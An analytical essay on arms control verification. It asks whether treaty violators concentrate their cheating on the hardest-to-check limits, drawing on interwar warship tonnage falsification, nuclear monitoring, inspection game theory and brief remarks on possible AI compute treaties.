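# Where violators cheat when only some treaty limits can be verified

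## Treaties with several limits and unequal means of checking them

Most arms control treaties cap both the number of weapons and some property of each weapon, such as its size or load. The parties must check each other's compliance, and some limits are far easier to check than others. A government that wants more than a treaty allows can choose which limit to break, and a natural guess is that it will break the one its rivals are least able to check. About a century of naval and nuclear agreements provides evidence for testing this guess. Researchers have since proposed agreements on artificial intelligence (AI), which could also cap several quantities that differ greatly in how easily they can be checked.

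The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the fleets of the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy by number of ships, gun size and ship weight. Its text, printed in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), lists by name the battleships each power could keep and limits new ones to 35,000 tons and 16-inch guns. Each navy could build as many cruisers as it liked, provided they weighed no more than 10,000 tons and carried guns no larger than 8 inches. The Italian heavy cruiser *Gorizia*, commissioned in December 1931, had eight 8-inch guns, the largest allowed, but weighed about 11,700 tons by the treaty's own measure, roughly 1,700 tons over the limit.

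A foreign naval attaché could have checked the number of ships fairly easily, since a cruiser takes a year or more to build and then regularly enters and leaves harbours. Guns are harder to check, and outsiders could be unsure of their size even though they sit on deck. After the British sank the German battleship *Bismarck* in May 1941, the Daily Express (1941) was still repeating a suggestion that it had carried 16-inch guns, although Germany had declared 15-inch ones.

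A ship's weight is harder for an outsider to check. A floating ship weighs as much as the water it pushes aside, so the outsider needs to know the shape of the hull below the waterline, and must then subtract whatever the treaty left out. The Washington powers counted "standard displacement", the weight of a ship fully manned and equipped but without fuel or reserve boiler water. The naval history blog Naval Gazing (2018) explains that they needed a definition of this kind because a limit in tons means little until everyone agrees on what to weigh.

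In August 1936 a tank of aviation fuel exploded aboard *Gorizia* off Tangier, and the crew took the ship to Gibraltar for repairs. British officials examined it in dry dock and concluded that it exceeded 10,000 tons, but lodged no formal complaint.

### What the limits stand for

The delegates at Washington wanted to restrain the fighting power of rival fleets. They could not count fighting power, so they limited the number of ships, their tonnage and the bore of their guns, which usually go with it. Nuclear negotiators later did the same with launchers. *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) explains that they did so because missile silos, submarines in port and bombers on airfields can be counted in satellite images. Digging one silo for an American Minuteman missile threw up about 1,100 cubic metres of earth. In 2021 analysts outside government needed only two months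 to find and publicise hundreds of new silos in northern China. Photographs cannot show the warheads inside a closed missile, and New START, the US–Russian treaty whose term ran to February 2026, counted every nuclear bomber as one warhead, however many bombs it carried.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, gives two reasons why international inspectors concentrate on uranium and plutonium. Getting weapon-usable material is the hardest step in making a bomb, and the material is unusually easy to track because it is rare and radioactive. Baker looks for something similar in AI and suggests that an agreement could apply to training runs above some threshold of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Like nuclear material, compute is a stand-in for what governments worry about, which in this case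 is what the model can do. Baker accepts that the threshold would have to move as better algorithms achieve the same capability with less compute.

When a treaty limits a proxy for the threat the parties fear, the threat can grow while the proxy stays within the limit. For example, a designer can make a 10,000-ton cruiser more capable without increasing its tonnage.

Three kinds of conduct occur in and around this gap, though accusers tend to call them all cheating. A *violation* breaks a rule that the party has accepted, as *Gorizia*'s surplus 1,700 tons did. *Circumvention* defeats a treaty's purpose without breaking its text. The Washington negotiators foresaw that a navy might put a flight deck on a battleship and call it an aircraft carrier. Naval Gazing notes that they prevented this by allowing a carrier no more than ten 8-inch guns. *Lawful substitution* puts effort into something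 that the treaty doesn't restrict, and that the other parties knew was unrestricted when they signed. For example, a navy that could build no more battleships was entitled to spend the money on cruisers.

The line between circumvention and lawful substitution is a matter of opinion, and that opinion usually depends on whose ships are involved. *Technology and politics*, a 1985 chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), notes that Washington and Moscow tended to treat whatever a treaty did not forbid as permitted. The chapter sorts alleged non-compliance into six types: deliberate breaches for military gain, acts against a treaty's spirit, negligence, acts that hamper checking, honest differences over wording, and misreadings of the evidence. Only the first is what the public means by cheating. An example of negligence emerged in 1975, when it was revealed that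 researchers at the US Central Intelligence Agency had kept samples of biological toxins that President Nixon had ordered destroyed. This was a violation under the definition above, though nobody at the top of the US government had chosen it.

### How states check one another

Specialists distinguish monitoring, which is gathering data, from verification, which Ifft's *Witness for the Prosecution* describes as a political judgment about whether a party is complying. The data come from three main sources.

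*National technical means* are a state's own satellites, radars and listening stations, which watch another state from outside its territory. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* points out that governments would run these systems for intelligence purposes anyway. In a treaty, each side also promises not to interfere with the other's systems or hide from them the weapons the treaty limits. The US–Soviet agreements of the 1970s relied almost entirely on national technical means for verification.

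In a *data exchange*, the parties give each other lists of the weapons the treaty limits, with types and locations, and report when they move or destroy one. Although a list proves nothing by itself, it gives the other side much less to look for, because a single missile at an unlisted location is evidence of a violation.

*On-site inspection* means sending people to check in person. Under the 1991 START treaty, inspectors could pick a deployed missile at random and at short notice, and confirm that it carried no more warheads than the exchanged data listed for it. According to Ifft, inspectors may report an "ambiguity", but their governments, which can also draw on other sources, decide whether to call it a "violation".

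No combination of the three is complete, and the negotiators never expected one to be. The standard that American officials used for the nuclear treaties of the 1970s was high confidence of detecting a *militarily significant* violation in time to respond. A system that met this standard could still miss smaller excesses. Observability, the chance that the other side notices an excess, therefore depends on the size of the excess as well as on what the treaty limits. In January 2025, almost two years after Russia suspended its participation in New START, the US State Department still had high confidence that Russia had not engaged in "large-scale activity" above the limits. Morić and Korda read this as a sign that remote monitoring can catch significant violations, particularly in missiles, submarines and bombers. That seems right, but the State Department's finding does not rule out smaller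 excesses.

### Two claims and three rivals

The guess about hidden cheating contains two claims. The first, *concentration*, is that at a given time most cheating involves the limited quantity that is hardest to observe. The second, *shift*, is that better checking of one limited quantity moves cheating to another.

Both claims start from ordinary deterrence. A government considering a violation weighs the benefits against the drawbacks, which the Congressional Research Service says include the consequences of being caught and the expense of hiding. If the chance of being caught is lower for one limit than for the rest, cheating on that limit is less risky. But concentration can be true when shift is false. Suppose Italy overloaded its cruisers because weight was hard to see, and Britain had then found a way to weigh every one of them. Italy might have fitted larger guns instead, which would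 have offset part of the benefit of better checking. Or it might simply have built lighter cruisers, in which case concentration would be true, shift would be false, and better checking would have kept its full benefit. Concentration can be tested by comparing violations of different limits at one date, but testing shift requires evidence from before and after checking improves.

Even under a limit that can't be verified, a state can hide only so much cheating. SIPRI's working hypothesis is that the more a violation matters militarily, the less likely it is to stay secret. SIPRI applies this to an American scenario in which the Soviet Union hides 500 long-range missiles in ordinary-looking industrial sheds across the country, and finds the scenario absurd because too many people would have to assemble, guard and control the missiles for too long. If SIPRI is right, cheating could be concentrated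 in the unverifiable limits and still not matter very much.

Three other explanations compete with the hypothesis, and each can account for *Gorizia* at least in part.

States may cheat wherever they gain most, largely regardless of how well a limit can be checked. A cruiser's armour, engines and guns all had to fit within the same 10,000 tons, so the weight limit constrained designers most. The Daily Express applied the same reasoning to *Bismarck*, arguing that the Germans could have given the ship far more armour if they had made it much heavier than they declared. For interwar warships, this explanation makes the same prediction as the explanation that cheating concentrates on the limits that are hardest to check, because weight was both the most valuable quantity and the hardest to see. Only a case in which the most valuable violation is not the hardest to detect can separate the two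 explanations.

States may instead exploit *vague wording*. Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, observe that many of the early US–Soviet compliance concerns came from vague or ambiguous treaty language. On this account, compliance problems are concentrated where the text is vague. This explanation is hard to separate from poor visibility because the two tend to occur together, since a quantity that is hard to measure is usually hard to define. The case of *Gorizia* helps somewhat to separate them. The Washington definition of standard displacement was fairly exact, and a disagreement about boiler water is unlikely to explain an excess of 1,700 tons.

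A rival explanation is that states mostly comply and the excesses are drift, as when a shipyard adds fittings and thicker plates without removing anything. Podvig and Woolf lend this some support in the nuclear case. Several of the treaties did little more than ratify forces that both sides would probably have chosen anyway, so exceeding the limits would have brought little military benefit. *Great strategic debate*, an article in the journal Foreign Policy, likewise found no significant advantage from cheating in the disputes over three arms control agreements of the 1970s. If drift is the explanation, excesses should be modest and should occur among well-meaning parties as well as hostile ones. They should also come without false paperwork, although an official who discovers an unplanned overrun may well falsify the figures to cover it.

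### What the record leaves out

Listing the known violations and the limits they broke cannot show which of these explanations is right. Perfectly hidden cheating leaves no record, and rivals make the most accusations about the quantities they watch most closely.

The distortion can be large. Suppose a navy builds forty overweight ships and ten with oversized guns, and outsiders detect one in ten of the weight violations but nine in ten of the gun violations. The record would then contain four violations of the weight limit and nine of the gun limit. A historian counting cases would conclude that the navy cheated mainly on guns, when four-fifths of its violations were of the weight limit. Dividing each count by its detection rate would recover the true numbers (4 ÷ 0.1 = 40, and 9 ÷ 0.9 = 10), but in real cases nobody knows the rates.

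Cold War accusations look very much like the product of such a filter. The United States spotted a large Soviet radar under construction near the Siberian city of Krasnoyarsk in the early 1980s, raised it with Moscow in 1983 and made the charge public soon afterwards. Podvig and Woolf agree that the radar broke the treaty on missile defences, but consider its military significance questionable. It was also very hard to hide. SIPRI wrote in 1985 that nobody had yet discovered a deliberate, secret violation for military advantage in the history of US–Soviet arms control. That could reflect either compliance or successful hiding, and the record alone is not enough to tell which.

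Politics also distorts the record. SIPRI describes how the middle layers of an intelligence service pass upwards what their superiors are inclined to believe. It says that American analysts screened out ambiguous signs of Soviet cheating in the 1970s and interpreted them in the worst way under President Reagan. Ifft recalls enforcers who mistook earthquakes for nuclear explosions and pipeline fires for attacks on satellites. A lack of evidence is just as easy to misread. Since nobody can prove that a state is hiding nothing, someone who believes that violators concentrate their cheating where it can't be verified can treat an empty record as confirmation, which makes the claim untestable.

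Baker recounts that nuclear inspectors who focused on the sites governments had declared repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Iraq came close to having a bomb despite inspections. This is what we would expect if violators concentrate their cheating where it is hardest to check, although here the difference is between places rather than quantities. However, the known cases include only those that someone eventually found or that a government gave up, which weakens the evidence.

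Better evidence has to come from sources that do not depend on the treaty's own monitoring, such as independent measurement. *Gorizia* is a good example because a fuel explosion, rather than suspicion about its weight, put the ship in a British dock. This is close to a random audit, though of only one ship. Captured ships can provide similar evidence, since the captor can measure the hull and has no reason to hide a violation.

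The richest evidence comes from archives that open later. After the Second World War, the Nuremberg judges recorded that Germany had falsified the displacement of its capital ships by 20 per cent, according to the text reproduced by the history website PHDN. Such evidence can still be disputed. When a prosecutor confronted Admiral Raeder, the former head of the German navy, with a fellow admiral's statement that Germany had disregarded its 1935 naval agreement with Britain, Raeder called this "perfectly wrong", above all for submarines. In the transcript at Harvard Law School (1946), he maintains that in 1938 the navy had still not built up to its submarine allowance. He was on trial, so his denial calls for caution. Hostile lawyers get to read a navy's files mainly when that navy has lost a war, so there is much more of this kind of evidence about the defeated than about the victors.

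## How a violator divides cheating among several limits

A government that would gain from breaking several limits has to decide how far to exceed each one. A simple model illustrates what this decision depends on, using invented numbers rather than figures for a real navy or missile force.

Suppose a treaty limits two quantities, A and B. Rivals can observe A fairly well but B only poorly. For example, A might be the guns of an interwar cruiser and B its weight. A violator exceeds one of the limits by x per cent and gains b for each percentage point. The chance that the other side notices is q·x², where q measures how observable the quantity is. If the other side notices, the violator suffers a penalty F, which might be sanctions, a rival's rearmament or the loss of the treaty.

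Squaring x makes a doubled excess four times as likely to attract notice. The formula only makes sense for small excesses, because a probability cannot rise above 1. The British Admiralty also believed that large excesses in tonnage were easier to detect than small ones. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) cites a 1932 British government paper to show that small violations could escape espionage but that "large excess would be readily detected" even without inspections.

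### Limits that a violator treats separately

If excess in A makes no difference to the value or the risk of excess in B, the violator can settle each on its own. The expected net gain from one quantity is bx − Fqx². Another percentage point always brings b, but the expected penalty it adds, 2Fqx, grows with the excess already there. The violator does best to stop where the two are equal:

x = b / (2Fq)

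The amount of cheating on each limit therefore rises with the ratio of its value to its observability. High value and low observability are compatible explanations for *Gorizia*'s surplus tons, and neither alone is enough to predict where the cheating goes.

If F = 200 and b = 2 for both quantities, and q is 0.01 for A and 0.001 for B, the violator's best excess is 0.5 per cent in A and 5 per cent in B. About nine-tenths of the cheating is then in B, the quantity that is harder to observe. If A is ten times as valuable, so that its b is 20, the best excess in A rises to 5 per cent, the same as in B. A harsher penalty does not change the division, because doubling F halves both excesses.

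In the same example, when A and B are equally valuable, the chance of discovery is 0.0025 for A and 0.025 for B. Rivals would catch the violator ten times as often on the limit they observe worse, because the violator exceeds it by so much more. When A is ten times as valuable as B, the excesses are equal, but the chance of discovery is 0.25 for A and still 0.025 for B. Someone counting detected violations would then wrongly conclude that most of the cheating was in A.

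Better checking of A has no effect on B in this version, because nothing about A appears in the formula for B. If observers become ten times better at noticing excess in A, the violator cuts that excess from 0.5 to 0.05 per cent and keeps the excess in B at 5 per cent. Cheating is concentrated on B, but none of it has shifted there from A. A historian who looked at shares could easily miss this, since B's share of all the cheating rises from 91 to 99 per cent. Evidence of a shift would have to show that the amount of cheating on B rose.

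These results depend partly on the squared formula. If the chance of discovery rose in proportion to the excess, each extra point would add the same risk, and a violator would do all its cheating on the limit that offered the best return. If rivals instead noticed nothing within some margin of error and everything beyond it, the violator would go to the edge of the margin on every limit, and differences in value would hardly matter. Real monitoring probably combines elements of each pattern.

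### When one excess can replace another

Shift occurs only if the two quantities are substitutes, meaning that more of one reduces the violator's need for the other. For example, a navy that wants more firepower might get it from heavier cruisers or from additional ones.

Suppose a violator needs 11 percentage points of excess in total and doesn't mind which limits they come from. The violator minimizes the chance of discovery by dividing the points so that one more would add the same risk in either quantity. With the same q values as before, that means 1 point in A and 10 in B, and the chance of discovery is 0.01 × 1² + 0.001 × 10² = 0.11.

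Now let rivals check A ten times better. The violator moves nearly all of A's excess into B, ending with about 0.1 and 10.9, and the chance of discovery creeps up from 0.11 to 0.12. If rivals make the same improvement in checking B instead, the violator's best division is 5.5 and 5.5, and the chance of discovery jumps to about 0.6. (Adding the two chances overstates the risk at this size. It is 0.51 if the two discoveries are independent and either would be enough.)

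Better checking causes shift in both cases, but far more when rivals improve their view of B. In that case 4.5 points move from B into A, compared with 0.9 points from A into B when rivals improve their view of A. But rivals can see the 4.5 points that move into A, so shift alone does not show that better checking has failed.

A violator may also give up the plan. Suppose the 11 points are worth 50 and F is still 200. The expected penalty is 22 at the start and 24 after rivals improve their checking of A, so the plan is still worthwhile. The same improvement in checking B raises the expected penalty to more than 100, and the plan is no longer worthwhile.

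A fixed target of 11 is an extreme assumption. A government willing to settle for less as cheating became riskier would move part of its excess from A to B and give up the rest. Better checking of A can still leave the other parties worse off if excess in B is more dangerous, because the checking shifts some cheating to B and barely raises the risk of discovery.

### Excesses that need each other

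Quantities can also be complements, meaning that more of one makes the other more valuable. An oversized gun needs a hull heavy enough to carry it, and a hidden stock of missiles is worth more with hidden launchers.

We can represent this by returning to the first set of numbers and letting each point of excess in A add 0.8 to the value of a point in B, and vice versa. The violator now chooses 2.5 per cent in A and 10 per cent in B, far more than before. If rivals then check A, the visible limit, ten times better, cheating on A falls to about 0.2 per cent. Cheating on B, the hidden limit, falls by nearly half to 5.3 per cent, even though rivals check B no better than before.

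| Best excess, per cent | At the start | A checked ten times better | B checked ten times better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate limits | A 0.5, B 5 | A 0.05, B 5 | A 0.5, B 0.5 |
| Substitutes (total of 11) | A 1, B 10 | A 0.1, B 10.9 | A 5.5, B 5.5 |
| Complements | A 2.5, B 10 | A 0.2, B 5.3 | A 0.6, B 0.6 |

The way violations are punished can link two limits that have no technical connection. If the penalty is the same for one violation as for five, a government that already expects rivals to catch it violating one limit has little to lose by violating another.

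Nobody can tell from a treaty's text whether two of its limits are substitutes or complements, and the same pair may be both. Guns and weight are complements in the design of a single ship because bigger guns add weight, but a navy that cannot have bigger guns may turn to thicker armour instead, which also adds weight.

### The same problem in employment contracts

Economists have a well-developed theory of a closely related problem, in which an employer can measure only part of an employee's work. Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) begins with the dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill the basic skills in the tests and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing, which the tests did not measure.

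In the model, an employee divides effort among several tasks at some personal cost, and the employer can pay only for results that are measurable. For two tasks, of which the second is impossible to measure, the numerator of the formula for the best reward on the first is

B₁ − B₂ · C₁₂ / C₂₂

B₁ and B₂ are what a little more effort on each task is worth to the employer. C₁₂ is the amount by which extra effort on one task raises the cost of further effort on the other, and C₂₂ is how fast the cost of further effort on the second task rises with effort on that task. If the tasks compete for the employee's effort, C₁₂ is positive and the best reward for the measured task shrinks, sometimes to zero. If effort on one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the employer should reward the measured task more strongly. If C₁₂ is zero, the second term is zero and the employer can ignore the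 unmeasured task when setting the reward. These three cases correspond to substitutes, complements and separate limits in the treaty model.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that when a builder's care is essential and impossible to measure, a homeowner can do best to pay a flat fee, with no bonus for finishing on time. Applied literally to a treaty, this would mean checking the visible limit less strictly to avoid driving cheating into the hidden one. The numbers above do little to support that as a general policy. If the limits are separate or complements, checking A less strictly would only increase cheating. If they are substitutes, it would help only if excess in B did much more harm than excess in A.

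The two models also start from different assumptions. For most of their results, Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the employee's cost depends only on total effort, which guarantees that a reward for one task draws effort away from the rest. That is reasonable for a teacher with a fixed number of lessons, but a government has no fixed amount of cheating to divide among limits unless it is aiming for a particular level of military strength. The theory therefore supports the prediction that cheating shifts from one limit to another only where there are independent reasons to think the limited quantities are substitutes. Audits that suddenly tighten checks on one activity offer a more direct test of whether violators shift.

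### When the inspector can move too

The analysis so far treats the observability of each quantity as fixed, but inspectors can respond to what they expect violators to do. Game theorists have studied this since the early 1960s, when the US government commissioned work on arms control inspections. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys the resulting models, which now extend to auditing, insurance and environmental surveillance. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses a game with monitoring to study a pause in AI development.

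Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, explains the central idea with ticket checks on the Munich transport system. Passengers have no reason to pay if inspectors check nobody, but if inspectors check everybody, everybody pays and there are no fines to collect. The balance is reached when the chance of a check equals the fare divided by the fine. With a fare of 3 euros and a fine of 60, inspectors should check one passenger in twenty. A passenger then pays 3 euros on average with or without a ticket, so he has no reason to prefer either choice.

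The same reasoning applies to the timing of inspections. von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, analyses an inspector who has fewer visits than there are periods to cover, and a violator who can count the visits. Suppose there is one visit in two months and the violator wants to cheat once. If the visit always came in the same month, he could cheat safely in the other. When the penalty is as large as the gain, von Stengel's formulas give a one-in-three chance of a visit in the first month. The violator then expects the same return from cheating in either month.

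The inspector does better by committing publicly to this random schedule. In von Stengel's model, the violator then complies as long as any inspections remain, whereas without the commitment he sometimes cheats. The inspector commits only to the odds of a visit and must still keep its date secret.

With two limits instead of two months, an inspector who can shift effort between them will put more into whichever one the violator would gain more by breaking, and will keep adjusting until the violator is indifferent between them. *Verifying the absence of undeclared activities* (Canty and Avenhaus, 1996) derives a rule of this kind for sites within a country, with inspection probabilities that depend on each site's importance.

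Even with this indifference, violations can be unevenly spread, because the inspector must also have no reason to switch. Suppose a check on a ship's weight catches a violation only a tenth as often as a check on its guns, and both catches are equally useful. The inspector will be willing to divide effort between them only if weight violations are ten times as common. Some concentration in the hidden quantity can therefore persist even when inspectors can shift their effort freely. Avenhaus reports a related result for inspections divided among several categories, in which both inspection effort and illegal actions are concentrated where illegal action is most profitable.

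If inspectors can shift their effort between limits, a violator should gain no more by cheating on weight than by cheating on guns. If cheating on weight stays more advantageous for years, and violators keep exploiting it, the inspectors probably could not shift their effort to weight.

According to Avenhaus, a state stops cheating altogether once the chance of detection exceeds the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the penalty, assuming that a detected violator loses the gain. For the violator who stood to gain 50 and lose 200, this threshold is 20 per cent. Better checking of A brought the chance of detection to only 12 per cent, while better checking of B brings it well above the threshold.

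### Why inspectors cannot always follow the cheating

Sometimes the obstacle is physical, but Coe and Vaynman argue that the main obstacle is what else an inspector would see. In their model, one state might arm in secret and another wants to monitor it. Monitoring must be close enough to deter cheating but not reveal so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it learns than keep the agreement. Without this second requirement, the two states could always find an acceptable level of inspection, however tempting cheating was. Coe and Vaynman call the conflict between the two requirements the transparency–security trade-off.

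The interwar naval powers avoided the trade-off by doing without inspections. The Admiralty thought inspection "clearly unnecessary" for ship numbers and gun sizes. It opposed wider inspections partly because they might reveal that British stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, and American officials worried about what Japan might learn of their defences in the Philippines. Foreign navies that had doubts about a cruiser's weight therefore had no right to send someone to measure it. They had knowingly accepted this because they thought a small excess would not matter much.

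A refusal to admit inspectors is therefore weak evidence of cheating. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it went on obstructing inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and of his Special Security Office. That office was responsible for concealing the weapons programmes, but it also protected Saddam, and the US Central Intelligence Agency had penetrated earlier inspection teams. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off the war of 2003 would not have happened. The evidence cannot establish that, but their explanation of the obstruction is convincing. They also argue more generally, in the proofs that accompany their article, that a state with no agreement to protect keeps outsiders away to preserve its advantage in a conflict, even when everyone already knows that it is arming.

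Negotiators can sometimes make the trade-off less severe. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections anywhere at any time to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms either. The 1987 treaty allowed much narrower access. American officials had devised a sensor for the gate of a missile factory that could identify a banned missile as it left without revealing the design of the permitted ones. In the model, the sensor raised q for a hidden quantity with a level of intrusion both sides could accept.

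*Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, uses the term "demonstrable control" for the useful property of such a device, which is that the monitored state can confirm it collects only what the parties agreed. The article also identifies problems that no device can solve. If inspectors need the locations of military bases to verify a limit, the same information can be used to target those bases.

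The severity of the trade-off depends partly on the technology. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares 24 military technologies by how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses and by how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use them. Wide use matters because inspectors of a technology found everywhere will also see many other things. Military and civilian uses of nuclear technology are hard to tell apart, because the same plant can serve a power station or a bomb, but the technology is isolated enough for states to tolerate intensive inspections. Warships are easy to tell from cargo vessels, but inspectors in a shipyard could learn about other ships under construction. Drones and cyber weapons are hard to distinguish from civilian technology and are used everywhere, and states have reached almost no agreements to limit technologies of this kind. An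 article in War on the Rocks describes a similar difficulty in AI, where each added assurance may expose valuable information.

Governments seldom agree to limit things that nobody can check, so treaties usually leave out the militarily valuable things that are hardest to observe. If a government lawfully shifts its effort to something the treaty leaves out, the shift will not appear in any history of violations, however much it weakens the treaty.

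Vaynman and Volpe classify whole technologies, but a treaty on a single technology can contain limits that differ greatly in how observable they are, such as limits on the number of warships and on their weight.

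## Warship tonnage between the world wars

The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s are an unusually good test of whether violators concentrate their cheating where they are least likely to be caught, because the treaties limited the number, guns and weight of the same ships, and weight was the hardest of these to check. If violators do cheat this way, the navies that broke the treaties should have built ships that were too heavy while keeping to the limits on number and guns.

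### The limits and the declarations

| Agreement | Fleet totals, tons | Tons per ship | Largest gun | Number of ships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington, 1922 | Battleships: US and British Empire 525,000 each, Japan 315,000, France and Italy 175,000 each. Separate totals for aircraft carriers | Battleships 35,000, carriers 27,000, cruisers 10,000 | Battleships 16 inches, others 8 | Existing battleships listed by name, cruisers unlimited |
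| London, 1930 | Cruisers, destroyers and submarines of the US, Britain and Japan | Cruisers 10,000, as before | Heavy cruisers 8 inches, light cruisers 6.1 | Heavy cruisers: US 18, Britain 15, Japan 12 |
| Anglo-German, 1935 | 35 per cent of British tonnage, 45 per cent for submarines | None | None | None |
| London, 1936 | None | Battleships 35,000, new cruisers 8,000 | Battleships 14 inches, later 16, new cruisers 6.1 | None |

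A conference in 1927 failed to agree on a limit to the number of cruisers. Britain, the United States and Japan agreed on one in London in 1930. Their treaty, reproduced as NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, divided cruisers by gun size. It capped the number of heavy cruisers, those with guns above 6.1 inches, but only the total tonnage of light cruisers, at 100,450 tons for Japan.

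Germany joined the system through an exchange of notes with Britain in June 1935. The notes limited the German fleet as a whole but set no maximum for a single ship (*Note from the UK Secretary of State for Foreign Affairs*, 1935, NavWeaps). Germany formally accepted the 35,000-ton limit on battleships in a second agreement in July 1937.

Only Britain, France and the United States signed the London treaty of 1936. The treaty, printed in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, limited guns to 14 inches, but this limit would rise to 16 inches unless all the Washington powers accepted it by April 1937. Japan refused, so the limit rose. The fleet totals set by the earlier Washington and London treaties had expired at the end of 1936.

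With no inspections, the parties relied on each other's declarations. The Washington treaty (*Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States*, His Majesty's Stationery Office, 1924) required a navy replacing a battleship or carrier to tell the others the new ship's weight, waterline length, beam (greatest width) and draught (how deep the hull sits in the water). It had to report these figures when it laid the keel and again when it completed the ship. The 1930 treaty extended this requirement to cruisers and smaller warships and added the calibre of the largest gun. By 1936 the parties also had to report a ship's horsepower and speed four months before starting work, and to report each January any important alterations to ships under construction.

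### Why outsiders could not weigh a ship

Standard displacement, the weight used in the treaty, included ammunition, stores, food and drinking water, but not fuel or reserve boiler water. A ton was 2,240 pounds, or 1,016 kilograms. The Americans had insisted on leaving out fuel, according to Naval Gazing's *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018). Their ships had to carry enough fuel to cross the Pacific, and a limit that counted it would have left them less weight for guns and armour than, say, Italian ships built for the Mediterranean.

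The definition was fair, but it excluded the weight of fuel, which every ship carries at sea. An observer could not tell how much fuel a passing cruiser was carrying, and so could not tell how much weight to subtract.

*Bismarck*'s excess over the 35,000-ton limit changed its draught by less than ordinary fuel and water could. A technical study on NavWeaps gives the ship a draught of 8.70 metres at its standard displacement of 41,673 tons and 9.30 metres at 45,202 tons, or about 59 tons per centimetre. At that rate, the excess lowered the ship by little more than a metre. Loading it for battle added nearly 8,500 tons and lowered it by another metre and a half.

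An observer could estimate a ship's length and beam from a good photograph, but these were of limited use for checking tonnage. Two ships of the same length and beam can differ by thousands of tons if one has a fuller hull or floats deeper. A naval architect could estimate a plausible weight from the visible guns, speed and size, but would have to guess the thickness of the armour and the strength of the hull, which were also hidden.

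### Declared and actual tonnage

| Ship | Navy | Declared or permitted tons | Actual standard tons | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Admiral Hipper* | Germany | 10,000 | about 14,000 | +40% |
| *Mogami* | Japan | 8,500 | 11,200 (after strengthening) | +32% |
| *Scharnhorst* | Germany | 26,000 | 31,300 | +20% |
| *Bismarck* | Germany | 35,000 | 41,700 | +19% |
| *Gorizia* (*Zara* class) | Italy | 10,000 | 11,683 | +17% |
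| *Littorio* | Italy | 35,000 | about 40,700 | +16% |
| *Lexington* | United States | 33,000 | 36,000 | +9% |
| *King George V* | Britain | 35,000 | about 36,700 | +5% |
| *Nelson* | Britain | 35,000 | about 33,300 | −5% |
| *Pensacola* | United States | 10,000 | about 9,100 | −9% |

The evidence is best for *Scharnhorst* and *Bismarck*, whose figures come from an internal German navy memorandum of February 1938 that survives in Harvard Law School Library's *Notes in German Navy records, on the size of German battleships* (1938). The figure for *Gorizia* comes from Military Wiki's *Italian cruiser Gorizia* and is consistent with what British officials concluded at Gibraltar. The figures marked "about" are rounded from those usually given in naval reference books, which can differ by a few hundred tons.

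Ships of the three navies that later fought as the Axis exceeded their declared weights by 16 to 40 per cent. British and American ships ranged from 9 per cent under to 9 per cent over, and the American navy was open about the largest excess, *Lexington*'s. Navy General Board, a naval history website, similarly writes that of the six powers designing or building battleships in the late 1930s, only Britain, France and the United States felt obliged to meet the limits.

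Germany falsified *Scharnhorst*'s declared weight even though the ship's true weight was below the 35,000-ton limit on individual ships. Japan declared *Mogami* at 8,500 tons although a cruiser could weigh 10,000, probably because every declared ton counted against Japan's light-cruiser allowance. At their real weight, the four ships of the class would have used 10,800 tons more than declared, over a tenth of that allowance.

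### Guns and numbers of ships

The same navies kept closely to the visible limits. *Gorizia* and *Admiral Hipper* had 8-inch guns, the largest allowed on a cruiser. Japan built exactly the twelve heavy cruisers it was allowed. Nobody has found a secret battleship, which would have been hard to hide because battleships take several years to build in shipyards that thousands of people can see.

Germany also kept to its fleet total for battleships, even by honest measurement. Its allowance was 183,750 tons, or 35 per cent of Britain's 525,000. The four new battleships really weighed 146,000 tons instead of the declared 122,000, and three older armoured ships weighed about 34,000. That makes 180,000 tons, just inside the allowance. Admiral Raeder made the same argument at his trial, recorded in Battleship Bismarck Website's *Grossadmiral Raeder Testimony at the Nuremberg Trials* (1946), and the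 arithmetic supports him. (He had to correct a fellow admiral's affidavit, which listed the three older ships at their official 10,000 tons each.)

Concentration predicts this pattern, but the contrast also arose partly because the weight limit constrained battleship designers and the gun limit hardly did. *Sea Terror*, an October 1934 newspaper report preserved by Papers Past, announced that *Littorio* and its sister ship would carry 16-inch guns, the maximum allowed. Italy gave them 15-inch guns, as Germany did *Bismarck*. A navy that chooses guns smaller than the limit has no reason to break it, so its compliance isn't evidence that it feared being caught.

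*Mogami* is a better test because Japan clearly wanted larger guns on it. Japan completed the ship in 1935 with fifteen 6.1-inch guns, which kept it classed as a light cruiser. In 1939 and 1940, after leaving the treaties, Japan refitted all four ships of the class with 8-inch guns. A reader's comment on Naval Gazing adds that the designers sized the original turret rings for 8-inch mountings. If so, Japan had planned the change from the start. It exceeded the declared weight immediately but didn't fit the larger guns until it was legally free to do so.

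Exceeding the tonnage limit and switching early to 8-inch guns would both have been valuable to Japan, but it committed only the tonnage violation, which was hard to see. That is difficult to explain if states cheat wherever they gain most. However, this evidence comes from only one class of ship, and the early switch would also have taken Japan over its limit of twelve heavy cruisers, so rivals would have had two chances to notice.

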